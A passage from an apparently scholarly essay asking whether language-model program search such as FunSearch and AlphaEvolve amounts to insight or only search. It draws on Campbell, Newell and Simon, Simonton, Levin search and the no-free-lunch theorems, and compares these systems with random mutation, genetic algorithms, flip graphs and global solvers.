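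Lenat then tried to make the program discover new heuristics, which were also written in Lisp. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of edits now almost always produced useless rules. So he designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. In the new program, Eurisko, simple edits usually produced meaningful variants again.

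This is close to an ablation, since the program was still looking for heuristics and the main change was the language, but the evidence was informal. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

AM's edits needed little knowledge because Lisp already contained so much of it. Python, its libraries and the human-written skeleton may likewise supply some of the knowledge in FunSearch. A random mutator that edits Python inside the same skeleton would benefit from them too. An ordinary Python interface gave better results in Sodarace, which resembles Lenat's experience with Lisp, though in Sodarace the notation had to suit the model's training rather than the subject.

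AM also illustrates how inherited knowledge can run out. Lenat and Brown say it eventually reached its limit because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. A language model starts with far more knowledge, but that knowledge is also fixed unless the model keeps learning.

### Whose insight is it?

If the model's knowledge comes from people, a critic can say that the insight is human too and that the system merely recombines it. This differs from Davis's argument that the model uses no mathematical knowledge, which would leave it little human mathematics to recombine.

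The history of AM and Eurisko gives the critic some support. AM's "numbers" were lists containing only the symbol T, and Haase points out that Lenat linked them to actual numbers by giving the concept that name. Eurisko won a 1981 tournament of the fleet-building game Traveller with principles it had discovered "with some help from its inventor", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*.

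The usual reply is that human researchers inherit most of their ideas too. Zhang and colleagues adapt Newton's remark about the shoulders of giants to say that modern AI stands on giant human datasets. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that invents its own training tasks, and compares the system's archive to the scientific literature, in which researchers study a few earlier works, develop an idea, check that it is new and publish it for others to build on. Recombining old ideas can also produce something nobody knew, as FunSearch did with its cap set of 512 points.

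The reply refutes the general claim that inherited ideas cannot lead to new insight, but it doesn't show that these systems use inherited ideas as researchers do. Haase's own test, whether a program can use its discoveries to make further ones, is more informative. AM's step from lists to numbers failed this test because the same step could not develop the resulting concept further, and AM used the step only once.

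FunSearch does better because its evolved programs help produce others. But people had to carry discoveries from one run to the next, as they did with the symmetry that led to a new skeleton.

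## The view that search and insight differ only in degree

Davis thinks FunSearch's model searches without insight. Defenders of the model reply that it supplies insights people had earlier. Both sides treat insight as something other than search, a division that some psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers had already rejected. In their view, people also find new ideas by producing candidates and testing them, and an insight is the result of a search that prior knowledge has made very short.

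### Campbell on blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the most general version of the argument in a 1960 paper on creative thought and restated its core in his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). He compares a modern physicist with a virus-like ancestor. The lineage connecting them gained a great deal of knowledge that nobody supplied ready-made. Campbell argues that each real gain went beyond what was already known, since otherwise it would only have applied old knowledge. The step that led to it was therefore made without foresight, and was in that sense blind.

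Campbell makes three claims:

1. All genuine increases in knowledge depend on blind variation and selective retention. Something must produce variants, something must select among them consistently, and something must preserve the winners.
2. Many processes shorten this procedure. They can do so because they contain knowledge about the world that blind variation and selection produced earlier.
3. The shortcuts still involve blind variation and selection of their own at some level.

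Vision is Campbell's main example of a shortcut. An animal that sees a wall doesn't have to find it by walking into it, because generations of trial and error have already produced an eye.

A language model fits the second claim well, because the programmers who wrote its training data had already thrown away many bad attempts, so the model does not have to repeat them. FunSearch's many failed samples fit the third claim, because the model's knowledge did not extend to a cap set of 512 points.

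However, Campbell uses "blind" in a much weaker sense than it has in "blind mutation". He counts even an expert's careful guess as blind if the expert doesn't yet know whether it is right, so variants don't have to be random. A language model could therefore beat random edits by any margin without contradicting him, and the sceptics about FunSearch can't use his argument to show that the model adds little.

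In their preface to the same issue of *Evolution and Cognition*, Werner Callebaut and Rupert Riedl write that misunderstandings of the word "blind" kept AI researchers from seeing how well Campbell's ideas complement Herbert Simon's.

### Newell and Simon on intelligence as less search

Allen Newell and Simon, who were among the founders of artificial intelligence, say in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976) that stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. In program search, the evaluator is the test and the proposer is the generator. They hold that a system shows intelligence to the extent that its generator is likely to produce real solutions early.

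Their simplest example is the equation $AX+B=CX+D$. One generator could try numbers for $X$ until one works. A better one compares the equation with the target form, $X=E$, and removes the differences. It subtracts $CX$ from both sides, then $B$, and divides by $A-C$. This is still a search, since the generator produces one expression after another until one passes the test, but it never branches or makes an error. On this account, someone who immediately sees how to solve the equation is at the opposite end of the same scale from someone who tries numbers.

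Newell and Simon conclude that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence. Chess programs of their time examined up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and relied on recognising something like 50,000 patterns. But a hard enough problem can force even a knowledgeable searcher to make many attempts. We can therefore conclude little from FunSearch's use of a million samples until we know how many a less knowledgeable proposer would have needed.

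They also warned against using a computer's brute force to make up for a generator that uses little knowledge of the problem, because the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. The warning proved too pessimistic for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 while examining up to about 200 million positions a second, although it also contained a good deal of human chess knowledge.

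### Dennett on testing in the head

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that even works of genius come from a cascade of generate-and-test processes. In two books of the 1990s he arranged creatures in a "Tower of Generate and Test", which Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, summarises as follows:

- **Darwinian creatures** adapt only through mutation and natural selection.
- **Skinnerian creatures** also learn by trial and error during their lives.
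- **Popperian creatures** can test an action internally and discard bad options before trying them.
- **Gregorian creatures** use social tools, especially language.

FunSearch doesn't fit neatly on any floor. Its language comes from people, which is a Gregorian advantage, but it runs every program the model writes, much as a Skinnerian creature tries out its actions. The model's prior makes broken programs rarer, which saves trials as internal testing would, but the model can avoid bad programs without predicting what they would do. AlphaEvolve's model looks more Popperian when it writes that an image classifier is too small and then enlarges it. To count as Popperian, it would have to reject some options because of what it predicts they would do.

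The tower also doesn't establish that the difference is only one of degree, because creatures on every floor could generate and test while one floor still differed in kind from the next. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that it isn't obvious how adjusting existing traits could produce human abilities that look like real discontinuities. Dennett (2019) agreed, and admitted he had said too little about how evolution could turn a Skinnerian creature into a Popperian one, or a Popperian into a Gregorian. He sketched an answer but said it was not a tested theory.

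### Simonton on degrees of sightedness

Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to repair this, first in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) and then in a later review, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022). Simonton describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. Let $g$ be the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset, $u$ its eventual usefulness, and $v$ how well the person knew that usefulness beforehand. (Simonton writes $p$ for $g$.) Sightedness $s$ and creativity $c$ are then

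$$s=guv,\qquad c=(1-g)\,u\,(1-v).$$

An idea is blind to the extent that $v$ is close to zero. The extreme cases show why the theory needs all three numbers.

| Kind of idea | $g$ | $u$ | $v$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine expertise | 1 | 1 | 1 | Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula |
| Idea that expertise excludes | 0 | 0 | 1 | A modern chemist explaining fire by phlogiston |
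| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | A familiar catalyst that works in a new reaction for unknown reasons |
| Creative discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | Archimedes' reported "Eureka" |

Most ideas are partly guided and partly blind. With $g=0.5$, $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, for example, sightedness and creativity are both 0.25. When James Watson used molecular models to find how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to work, so each had a $v$ of about 0.25.

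Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg reply that creative thought is guided, because people who know a field pursue promising directions. Stein and Lipton (1989) call this difficulty "the anomaly of guided variation" in the subtitle of *Where guesses come from*. Simonton answers that many critics never define "guided". If they mean that experts don't consider ideas they know to be useless, he accepts the point but finds it trivial, since such ideas would not have been creative.

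Avoiding edits that break a program can greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. If 999 of every 1,000 random edits break a program, a proposer that never makes those edits needs a thousandth as many trials, even if it chooses among the remaining edits at random.

Simonton also acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology. If creativity requires not knowing in advance whether an idea will work, then creative ideas are blind by definition. He maintains that the theory still makes testable predictions. One was that the share of a creator's works that succeed does not depend on how many works they produce, but several later studies challenged this prediction.

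### Measuring the advantage in bits

If search and insight lie on one scale, we should be able to measure how far apart two proposers are. Suppose each proposal solves a problem with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $E$ be the expected number of proposals up to and including the first success. The search always makes at least one proposal, and with probability $1-p$ that proposal fails and the search starts over. So $E=1+(1-p)E$, which gives $E=1/p$.

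A model that succeeds with probability $p_{\text{model}}$ therefore needs fewer trials than blind mutation by a factor of $p_{\text{model}}/p_{\text{blind}}$. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the advantage in bits, and each bit halves the expected number of trials. If a trial costs $c$, the expected cost of a solution is $c/p$, so the advantage after costs is

$$\text{net bits}=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{blind}}}-\log_2\frac{c_{\text{model}}}{c_{\text{blind}}}.$$

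Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries and blind mutation once in 100 million. The model's advantage is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If a model call costs 1,000 times as much as a random edit, and running the programs costs almost nothing, the price difference cancels 10.0 of those bits and leaves about 3.3, a tenfold saving.

The result changes if evaluation takes a lot of compute. Suppose a random edit takes 1 unit, a model call 1,000 and running a program 10,000. A trial then takes 11,000 units with the model and 10,001 without it, a ratio of about 1.1. The model's advantage falls only from 13.3 bits to about 13.2, so it still reduces the total compute roughly 9,000-fold. A model's knowledge is therefore most useful when each test is slow, as tests often are in AlphaEvolve. Applying the formula to a real system requires measured success rates,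 and the formula leaves out the compute used to train the model.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways, most importantly because evolution builds on earlier proposals. In the earlier example of a solution that needs three improvements, blind mutation supplied any given one with probability 1/1,000. Suppose a model does so with probability 1/100. If one proposal must contain all three, the expected number of trials is a billion for blind mutation and a million for the model, which gives the model an advantage of 10 bits. If the improvements have to come one at a time in a fixed order, and the evaluator rewards each one so that the archive keeps it, the numbers are about 3,000 and 300, and the advantage is only 3.3 bits. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the evaluator and archive as well as the model.

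Averages over several problems can mislead too. A model might solve half the problems in a set with probability 1/50 per try and be unable to solve the rest. Its average success rate is 1/100, which suggests 100 tries per problem, but the solvable problems take 50 tries on average and more tries don't help with the others.

Repetition causes a smaller error. A systematic search can avoid testing the same program twice, while a model may keep writing the same one, and repeated failures use up the budget without ruling out anything new.

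### Levin search

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure that makes the connection between brute force and prior knowledge exact. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a $2^{-\ell}$ share of the computer's time, so each additional bit halves the share. The programs must be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. If some program of $\ell$ bits produces and checks a solution in $t$ steps, the search finishes within about $2^{\ell}t$ steps.

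This is brute force in a sensible order. It needs no knowledge of the problem beyond a way to check answers, but it assumes that good programs tend to be short. A different prior can replace that assumption. If the prior gives probability $P$ to a program that solves the problem in $t$ steps, and the search gives the program that share of its time, the search finishes within about $t/P$ steps. Finding a program with a probability of one in a million then takes about a million times its running time, or about 20 bits of search. As $P$ approaches 1, the search approaches just running the right program. Only the prior changes along the way, as we would expect if insight is a short search.

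Levin search also makes precise the claim that FunSearch favours programs that are both short and fast. It scores a program by $\ell+\log_2 t$, its length in bits plus the log of its running time, so a program that is 20 bits shorter but a million times slower gains almost nothing. Davis's short program that tries every possible cap set scores very badly. In dimension 8 there are $2^{6561}$ subsets of the 6,561 points, so checking them all adds at least 6,561 bits. Listing the 512 points of the FunSearch set takes only about 2,600 bits.

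In FunSearch, the scores of earlier programs affect which ones it tries next, so it is not a Levin search. Levin's procedure keeps the same prior throughout and gains nothing from a program that nearly solves the problem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Newell and Simon observed that if solutions lay scattered at random, no searcher could be more intelligent than another, only luckier. Two decades later, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a mathematical result in the same spirit. Let $f$ be a function that gives every candidate a score, and let $d$ be the sequence of scores that a search method $a$ sees in its first $m$ tests of different candidates. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

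$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible $f$. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, including random search.

To see why, suppose there are three programs, each scoring 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the scores. Whichever program a method tests first, it finds a 1 in four of the eight cases. By the second test it has found a 1 in six cases, and by the third in seven. Choosing the second program based on the first score doesn't help, because among the cases where the first program scores 1, the next scores 1 in exactly half. Past results carry no information about untested programs, so an archive that kept the worst programs would do as well on average as one that kept the best.

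The theorem does not imply that random search is as good as any other method on the problems people care about. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that treating all problems as equally likely is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always turns one problem in the set into another in the set. They also show that practical classes of problems are unlikely to have this property. Program search lacks it because two programs that differ only in a comment build the same cap set and must get the same score, while shuffling could give them different scores.

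The theorem does imply that a method needs a match with its problems to beat random search. Wolpert and Macready express this as

$$P(d\mid m,a)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a)\,P(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of facing problem $f$. The first factor in the sum describes the method and the second describes the world, and performance depends on how well they line up. It is not enough for the world to contain patterns. The method has to suit the particular patterns that are there.

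This gives some support to the idea of a single scale, because even blind mutation with an archive assumes that small changes to a good program are more promising than starting afresh. A language model relies on many more assumptions, learned from human code. But the theorem doesn't rank real proposers. It also counts only the number of different candidates tested, so it can't show whether a model's better guesses are worth the resources needed to produce them.

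### What a success rate leaves out

Someone could accept this mathematics and still object that understanding does more than shorten a search. It also lets you explain why a solution works, apply what you learned to new cases and change the problem itself, and a success rate on one problem doesn't measure any of these.

Suppose two proposers each write a successful program once in 10,000 tries, but only the first can tell which of its programs will work, and why, before anyone runs them. They have the same success rate but different values of $v$, and Simonton notes that without $v$ a lucky guess looks the same as expertise. The trivial seed program for cap sets shows what an explanation adds. Running it in dimensions 2, 3 and 4 gives scores of 4, 8 and 16, which suggests that the score doubles with each added dimension. The argument that any point containing a 2 completes a line with two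 earlier points proves this pattern for every dimension, which makes further runs unnecessary.

Someone who places search and insight on a single scale can answer that foresight is also measurable. An experimenter could ask the model to predict each program's score before the evaluator runs it. Good predictions would be evidence of knowledge that the success rate doesn't measure, though a model could predict well without being able to give a reason.

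The programs that Newell and Simon knew were poor at transfer. A chess program would discover a weakness in one position and have to discover it again in the next. Newell and Simon describe work by Hans Berliner on tracing a weakness back to the move that caused it, so that a program could expect the same weakness in any position that followed from that move. One could also measure transfer in bits, by letting a system solve one problem and then comparing its success rate on a related problem with that of a fresh copy. This measurement is separate from the first success rate, and a system with a very high first success rate could still show no gain from transfer.

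Changing the problem is the hardest of the three to fit into the formula. Newell and Simon's example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover it exactly. Trying every arrangement would eventually show that none works, but counting colours shows this without the search. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no exact covering exists.

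Newell and Simon suggest that this may still be search, but among ways of representing the problem, and they admit that this kind of search was largely unexplored. Their suggestion may be right, but the formula can't yet support it, because a success probability requires a definite set of possible proposals, and nobody has specified the set of representations from which a person picks the colours of the squares. FunSearch's designers made a comparable change, which FunSearch could not have made itself, when they switched from cap sets to admissible sets.

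## Does a language model beat blind mutation?

Calculating a language model's advantage in bits requires its success rate and that of a blind proposer on the same problem. The FunSearch paper came close to measuring this by replacing the model with random edits and keeping the rest of the system the same. The version with the model performed clearly better. On several other problems, however, methods without a language model have matched or beaten systems that use one. In most of these cases, people had found a better way to search than randomly editing a program.

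### Random edits inside FunSearch

The test problem was the admissible set with 3,003 elements, known as I(15,10). To make a random edit, the mutator inserts a new variable somewhere in the program and sets it to the result of a random operation. The operation can be ordinary arithmetic or a numerical function such as a median or a square root, and its inputs are existing variables or random constants. The mutator also deletes each operation with probability 0.1 and sometimes swaps one operation or input for another.

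The mutator made random edits from a fixed set of operations. Romera-Paredes and colleagues adjusted this set so that the mutator could in principle reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found. Even with those programs as a guide, they kept finding missing operations and had to add them by hand, whereas a language model doesn't need a list of possible edits.

Codey and the random mutator each had five runs. Two of the Codey runs completed the set within 2.5 million programs. The random mutator's runs all remained at least 240 elements short, even after it had generated more than 50 million programs. By then, the runs had stopped improving.

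The trivial starting program leaves 1,161 elements missing, so random edits closed up to 79 percent of the gap. This is a good result for a method that uses no knowledge of code, and it shows how much the skeleton and the archive contribute. But FunSearch's best run came within 75 elements after fewer than 90,000 calls to the model, while the random mutator made more than 500 times as many attempts.

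The plateau weakens the case for blind mutation more than the slow progress does. If random edits kept succeeding at a low rate, running more of them could eventually make up for the slow progress, since each trial takes little compute. On a plateau, extra trials achieve nothing. Progress may have stopped because improving the programs in the archive required several changes that only help together, which random edits are very unlikely to make at once.

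The experiment tested only one mutator on one problem. The published list of operations contains no comparisons, conditions or loops, so the mutator could not easily write a program that treats different cases differently. A better-designed mutator might have made more progress.

### Repairing several bugs at once

Lehman and colleagues directly tested whether a proposer can make several coordinated changes at once. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 2, then introduced up to five bugs. The first four are misnamed variables, such as `c1` instead of `b1`, and the fifth changes the 2 to a 3. Each proposer had to fix all the bugs in a single edit.

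The random mutator's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, as expected if it has to fix each bug independently by chance. With all five bugs, it failed in all 100,000 attempts.

The language model could fix all five bugs, even though it had only 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its success rate held up as the number of misnamed variables grew and dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind. Four misnamed variables are closer to a single repeated problem for the model, whereas the random mutator has to fix each one separately.

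A second test used the formula $ax^2+bx+c$ with one or both plus signs changed to minus. Changing both signs instead of one greatly reduced the random mutator's success rate but did not affect the model's.

The researchers gave the random mutator one advantage by restricting it to single-symbol replacements, the only kind of change these repairs needed. But the model had extra information from a comment explaining what the parity function should return and from the message "Fixed bugs". The test therefore measures both how well the model uses a description and how well it coordinates its changes.

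In a full evolutionary search, the archive can keep partial repairs, but only if they score better. A Python function crashes when it uses an undefined variable, so repairing three of four misnamed variables may score no higher than repairing none. The model's ability to coordinate changes is most useful when the intermediate programs don't run.

### A genetic algorithm with a higher score

An experiment at IBM seems to favour blind mutation. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, used language models to look for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code stores $k$ logical qubits, the units of quantum information, in a larger number $n$ of physical qubits, so that a few errors do not destroy the information. Its distance $d$ is the fewest physical qubits an error must affect to change the stored information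 undetected.

A good code has a high value of $kd^2/n$. The "gross code", a standard point of comparison, stores $k = 12$ logical qubits in $n = 144$ physical ones with distance $d = 12$, which gives a value of 12.

Two short polynomials define each code in the family that the IBM team searched. The evolving programs generate these pairs for any chosen code size. To compare the language models with other proposers, the researchers summed the largest $k$ that each method found at each of eight settings. They left out distance because the quick estimates used during the search could be up to 12 times too high.

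| Method | Reported evaluations | Sum of the largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, unchanged | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random polynomials | 80,000 per run | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm changing polynomials | 80,000 per run | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm changing programs | 14,000 over five runs | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm that changes programs works on the same kind of program as the language model does. It alters numbers and loop limits, and copies, deletes, reorders and inserts blocks of code. It scored 47 percent higher than the model.

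However, the genetic algorithm's highest-scoring codes can't correct an arbitrary single error, because that requires a distance of at least 3 and theirs is at most 2. Its score didn't penalise short distances, so it produced codes that store about half as many logical qubits as they have physical ones, which is easy when the code doesn't have to protect them.

The model's score of 704 has a similar weakness. It includes a code with 64 logical qubits in 144 physical ones, while no code of that size in IBM's verified catalogue stores more than 54. But the model's programs also produced useful codes, such as one that stores 16 logical qubits in 288 physical ones with distance 12, for a value of 8. No new code that can't be split into smaller ones beat the best earlier value for its size.

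The evaluation counts are also misleading, because they appear to count different things. The starting program alone is listed with 21,962 evaluations, so the language model's figures presumably count candidate codes, and one program can generate many of those. The genetic algorithm's 14,000 matches the number of programs it tested, about 2,800 in each run. The model's first campaign had only 100 iterations, with one proposed edit in each. The genetic algorithm therefore probably tested far more programs than the model did.

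Cruz-Benito and colleagues suggest that one of the model's edits showed a kind of structural insight that random edits could not produce. The model identified that the code with the highest $k$ used only one variable in each polynomial, and it wrote a new strategy that generated more codes of this type. This edit raised the program's score by 40 percent.

The example is less impressive than it sounds, because people had already put the same strategy into the library of code blocks that the genetic algorithm could insert. The idea also mainly exploited a flaw in the score, since every code of this type in IBM's catalogue has a distance of only 2 or 4. Still, the model turned a pattern in an earlier result into a general rule that no one had given it.

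The experiment therefore does not show which proposer is better at finding good codes. A fair comparison would give both proposers the same number of programs and a score that includes the true distance.

### Random walks through multiplication methods

Random changes can work very well if every change leaves a valid candidate, as in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices.

A multiplication scheme is a list of products. Each product takes a combination $u$ of entries from the left matrix, multiplies it by a combination $v$ of entries from the right matrix, and adds the result to some entries $w$ of the answer. We can write such a product as $u\otimes v\otimes w$, and the number of products is the number of multiplications. If two products have the same $u$, we can rewrite them:

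$$u\otimes v\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes w'
=u\otimes(v+v')\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes(w'-w).$$

Expanding the right-hand side produces two extra terms, $u\otimes v'\otimes w$ and its negative, which cancel. The new scheme is therefore still correct and uses the same number of multiplications. This change is a "flip". After many flips, two products may happen to share both $u$ and $v$, and then they merge into one:

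$$u\otimes v\otimes w+u\otimes v\otimes w'=u\otimes v\otimes(w+w').$$

This saves a multiplication.

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, used this as a search method. They started from a known scheme, such as the standard way to multiply matrices, and made random flips while looking for products to merge. Their random walk beat the record for 5×5 matrices set by AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to find multiplication schemes.

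Later improvements came from better moves. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a step that temporarily increases the number of multiplications, which lets the walk escape from dead ends. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, considered only symmetric schemes, which makes the search space much smaller but puts schemes without the symmetry out of reach. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026), this approach led to new records for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, added moves between matrices of different sizes.

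The walk chooses flips at random, but it benefits from a great deal of human knowledge. Mathematicians worked out which changes preserve correctness, so the walk never has to test a scheme that gives wrong answers. Flips suit matrix multiplication much as Lisp suited AM's mathematics.

The flip graph records and AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 complex matrices are not a controlled comparison. Many flip graph searches use arithmetic modulo 2, where every coefficient is 0 or 1, so they cannot find methods with complex coefficients.

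The number 48 was not new in every sense. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd showed how to save multiplications when the order of the factors doesn't matter. For four pairs of numbers,

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1b_1+a_2b_2+a_3b_3+a_4b_4={}&(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)+(a_3+b_4)(a_4+b_3)\\
&-a_1a_2-a_3a_4-b_1b_2-b_3b_4.
\end{aligned}$$

A 4×4 product has 16 entries, and each needs the two multiplications on the first line, which makes 32. The products $a_1a_2$ and $a_3a_4$ depend only on the row, and $b_1b_2$ and $b_3b_4$ only on the column, so the computer can reuse them. They add two multiplications for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, so the total is $32+8+8=48$.

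Winograd's method fails if the entries are matrices, because then $ab$ and $ba$ can differ. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods keep the factors in order, so they still work. One can divide a large matrix into blocks, apply either method to the blocks, and repeat this inside each block, so that the savings multiply. AlphaEvolve's achievement was to reach 48 multiplications without assuming that $ab = ba$.

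Davis's objection that the method needs complex numbers is out of date. In 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a method that uses 48 multiplications, keeps the factors in order and needs no complex numbers. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (Wood, 2025) cites their result and applies random flips to the easier case that Winograd studied.

### General-purpose solvers

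A global solver is another alternative to a language model. The user describes a problem with equations and inequalities, and the solver searches for the best values of the unknowns, ruling out regions that cannot contain a better answer. It needs no training on human code, but someone has to write the problem in a form it accepts.

One of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems is to pack regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. Each small hexagon has two coordinates and an angle, so 11 of them give 33 unknowns. Berthold and colleagues solved this problem with solvers such as Xpress and SCIP. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, compare the results with those of AlphaEvolve and their own system:

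| Method | Outer side, 11 hexagons | Outer side, 12 hexagons |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier human packing | 3.9434 | 4.0000 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 3.9419 |
| Global solvers | 3.9249 | 3.9417 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 3.9416 |

The solvers beat AlphaEvolve on both problems, although the difference for 12 hexagons is tiny. So a system without a language model can do better than AlphaEvolve, at least for small packings. The table compares only the packings, so we can't tell from it which method used less computing time.

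ImprovEvolve does slightly better still by combining the two kinds of search. The language model writes functions that create a packing, improve it and disturb it at random. A conventional procedure then repeatedly disturbs and improves the packing, keeping the best result. The model supplies knowledge about how to move hexagons, and the random disturbances help the search escape packings that small adjustments can't improve.

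The program that ImprovEvolve evolved for 11 hexagons also found record packings for 12, 15 and 16. The solvers still had better packings for 14, 17 and 23. After a person replaced the program's optimisation method and changed some settings, it matched the solvers' result for 14 and improved on their results for 17 and 23.

FunSearch's comparison with a solver had the opposite result. The problem was to find complete admissible sets of five sizes. In the set I($n$,$w$), each element has $n$ coordinates, of which $w$ are 1 or 2 and the rest are 0. A complete set has one element for each way to choose the positions of the nonzero coordinates. The solver must therefore choose 1 or 2 for every nonzero coordinate, and the number of choices grows quickly.

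| Set | Elements | Choices between 1 and 2 | Solver alone | Solver with hints | FunSearch | FunSearch with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(9,5) | 126 | 630 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I(10,6) | 210 | 1,260 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| I(11,7) | 330 | 2,310 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| I(12,7) | 792 | 5,544 | no | no | yes | yes |
| I(15,10) | 3,003 | 30,030 | no | no | no | yes |

The hints were extra constraints that mathematicians had worked out from smaller sets, partly through what they called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". These hints helped the solver with two more sets. A symmetry that FunSearch's designers had noticed in its earlier results allowed the solver to complete the largest set.

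Searching for short programs helps here because a few lines of code can determine all 30,030 choices. The solver has no comparable way to use a short description unless someone supplies it. The hexagon problem, by contrast, had only 33 unknowns.

The comparison for I(15,10) is not quite fair, because the solver used the mathematicians' constraints and might have done better with FunSearch's symmetry. On the first four sets, though, FunSearch succeeded without being told about any symmetry, while the solver failed on the fourth even with its hints.

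### When the model's guesses are worth their cost

A language model's prior seems most useful when good solutions follow a short rule that a person might write as code. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2026) is a good test of this idea because it uses FunSearch and general-purpose solvers on closely related problems, only one of which has a known simple rule that appears to give the best answer.

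The task is to find a large set of strings of 0s and 1s that a receiver can still tell apart after some bits have gone missing. If only one bit can go missing, a simple method is to number the positions in a string of length $n$ from 1 to $n$, add up the positions of the 1s, and keep the string if the total is divisible by $n+1$. For $n=4$, this gives 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111. The 1s in 1001, for example, are in positions 1 and 4, which add up to 5. No two of these four strings can become identical when each loses one bit.

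FunSearch found a function that Weindel and Heckel proved equivalent to this rule for every length. The solvers matched the rule at lengths up to 12 but fell behind as the number of possible strings grew. At length 20, the function produces 49,940 strings, while the best solver found 30,440.

FunSearch's advantage disappears if two bits can go missing. At length 18, its best function gives 539 strings, while the best solver gives 567. With three missing bits at length 16, the solvers' best result is 42 strings, compared with 39 for FunSearch. FunSearch still writes short functions for these problems, but none of them captures a pattern as powerful as the rule for one missing bit. There may be no such pattern, or the model may be unable to find it.

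The rule for one missing bit is decades old and probably appears in the model's training data. The researchers also added a hint to the prompt to consider patterns and the number of 0s and 1s. They argue that the search rediscovered the rule rather than recalled it, because it never wrote the formula in its usual form. Under either explanation, the model's prior is useful here, whereas a solver that treats every string as a separate yes-or-no choice starts with no preference for arithmetic rules.

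These results don't separate the effect of the language model from the effect of searching for programs. A random mutator might also find a short rule if its list of edits included the right operations. FunSearch's test with random edits is still the most direct evidence that the model contributes something beyond the program format, at least when nobody has supplied a better set of edits.

The computing time a model uses matters less when testing is slow, as the calculation in bits showed, and testing was slow for FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating and testing two million programs takes 15 graphics processors and 160 evaluators two days and costs about $800 to $1,400. If all the hardware is busy throughout, each program takes about 1.3 seconds of graphics processor time to write and 14 seconds of evaluator time to test. Replacing the model with random edits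 would save only the 1.3 seconds. Testing 50 million random programs at that speed would take 25 times as much evaluator time as testing two million from the model.

Similarly, in IBM's quantum code search, checking the codes' distances exactly took more computing than running the language models. The model calls cost about $237 across five campaigns.

Reasoning at length before writing a function costs more per function, so it has to produce better functions to be worth the money. Weindel and Heckel gave each of their runs for two missing bits $120 to spend on a language model, and compared models that reasoned first with the same models answering directly. Answering directly produced 1.4 to 8.7 times as many functions and better results. Even with equal numbers of functions, reasoning did no better. The reasoning often described an ambitious idea and then rejected it as too slow or insufficiently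 justified, and the resulting function was simple.

This shows that a model's extra reasoning effort isn't always worth it, even on a problem where the model is useful. It doesn't show that reasoning is generally a waste in program search, and AlphaEvolve does benefit from stronger models.

Flip graphs are the extreme case. Checking for a merge takes almost no time, and every random move already leads to a correct scheme. If a computer can make a million flips a second, a model that takes one second to choose a flip has to find one that makes as much progress as a million random flips. For problems like this, it makes more sense to ask the model for a new kind of move than for the next move.

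## Does evolution add anything to repeated sampling?

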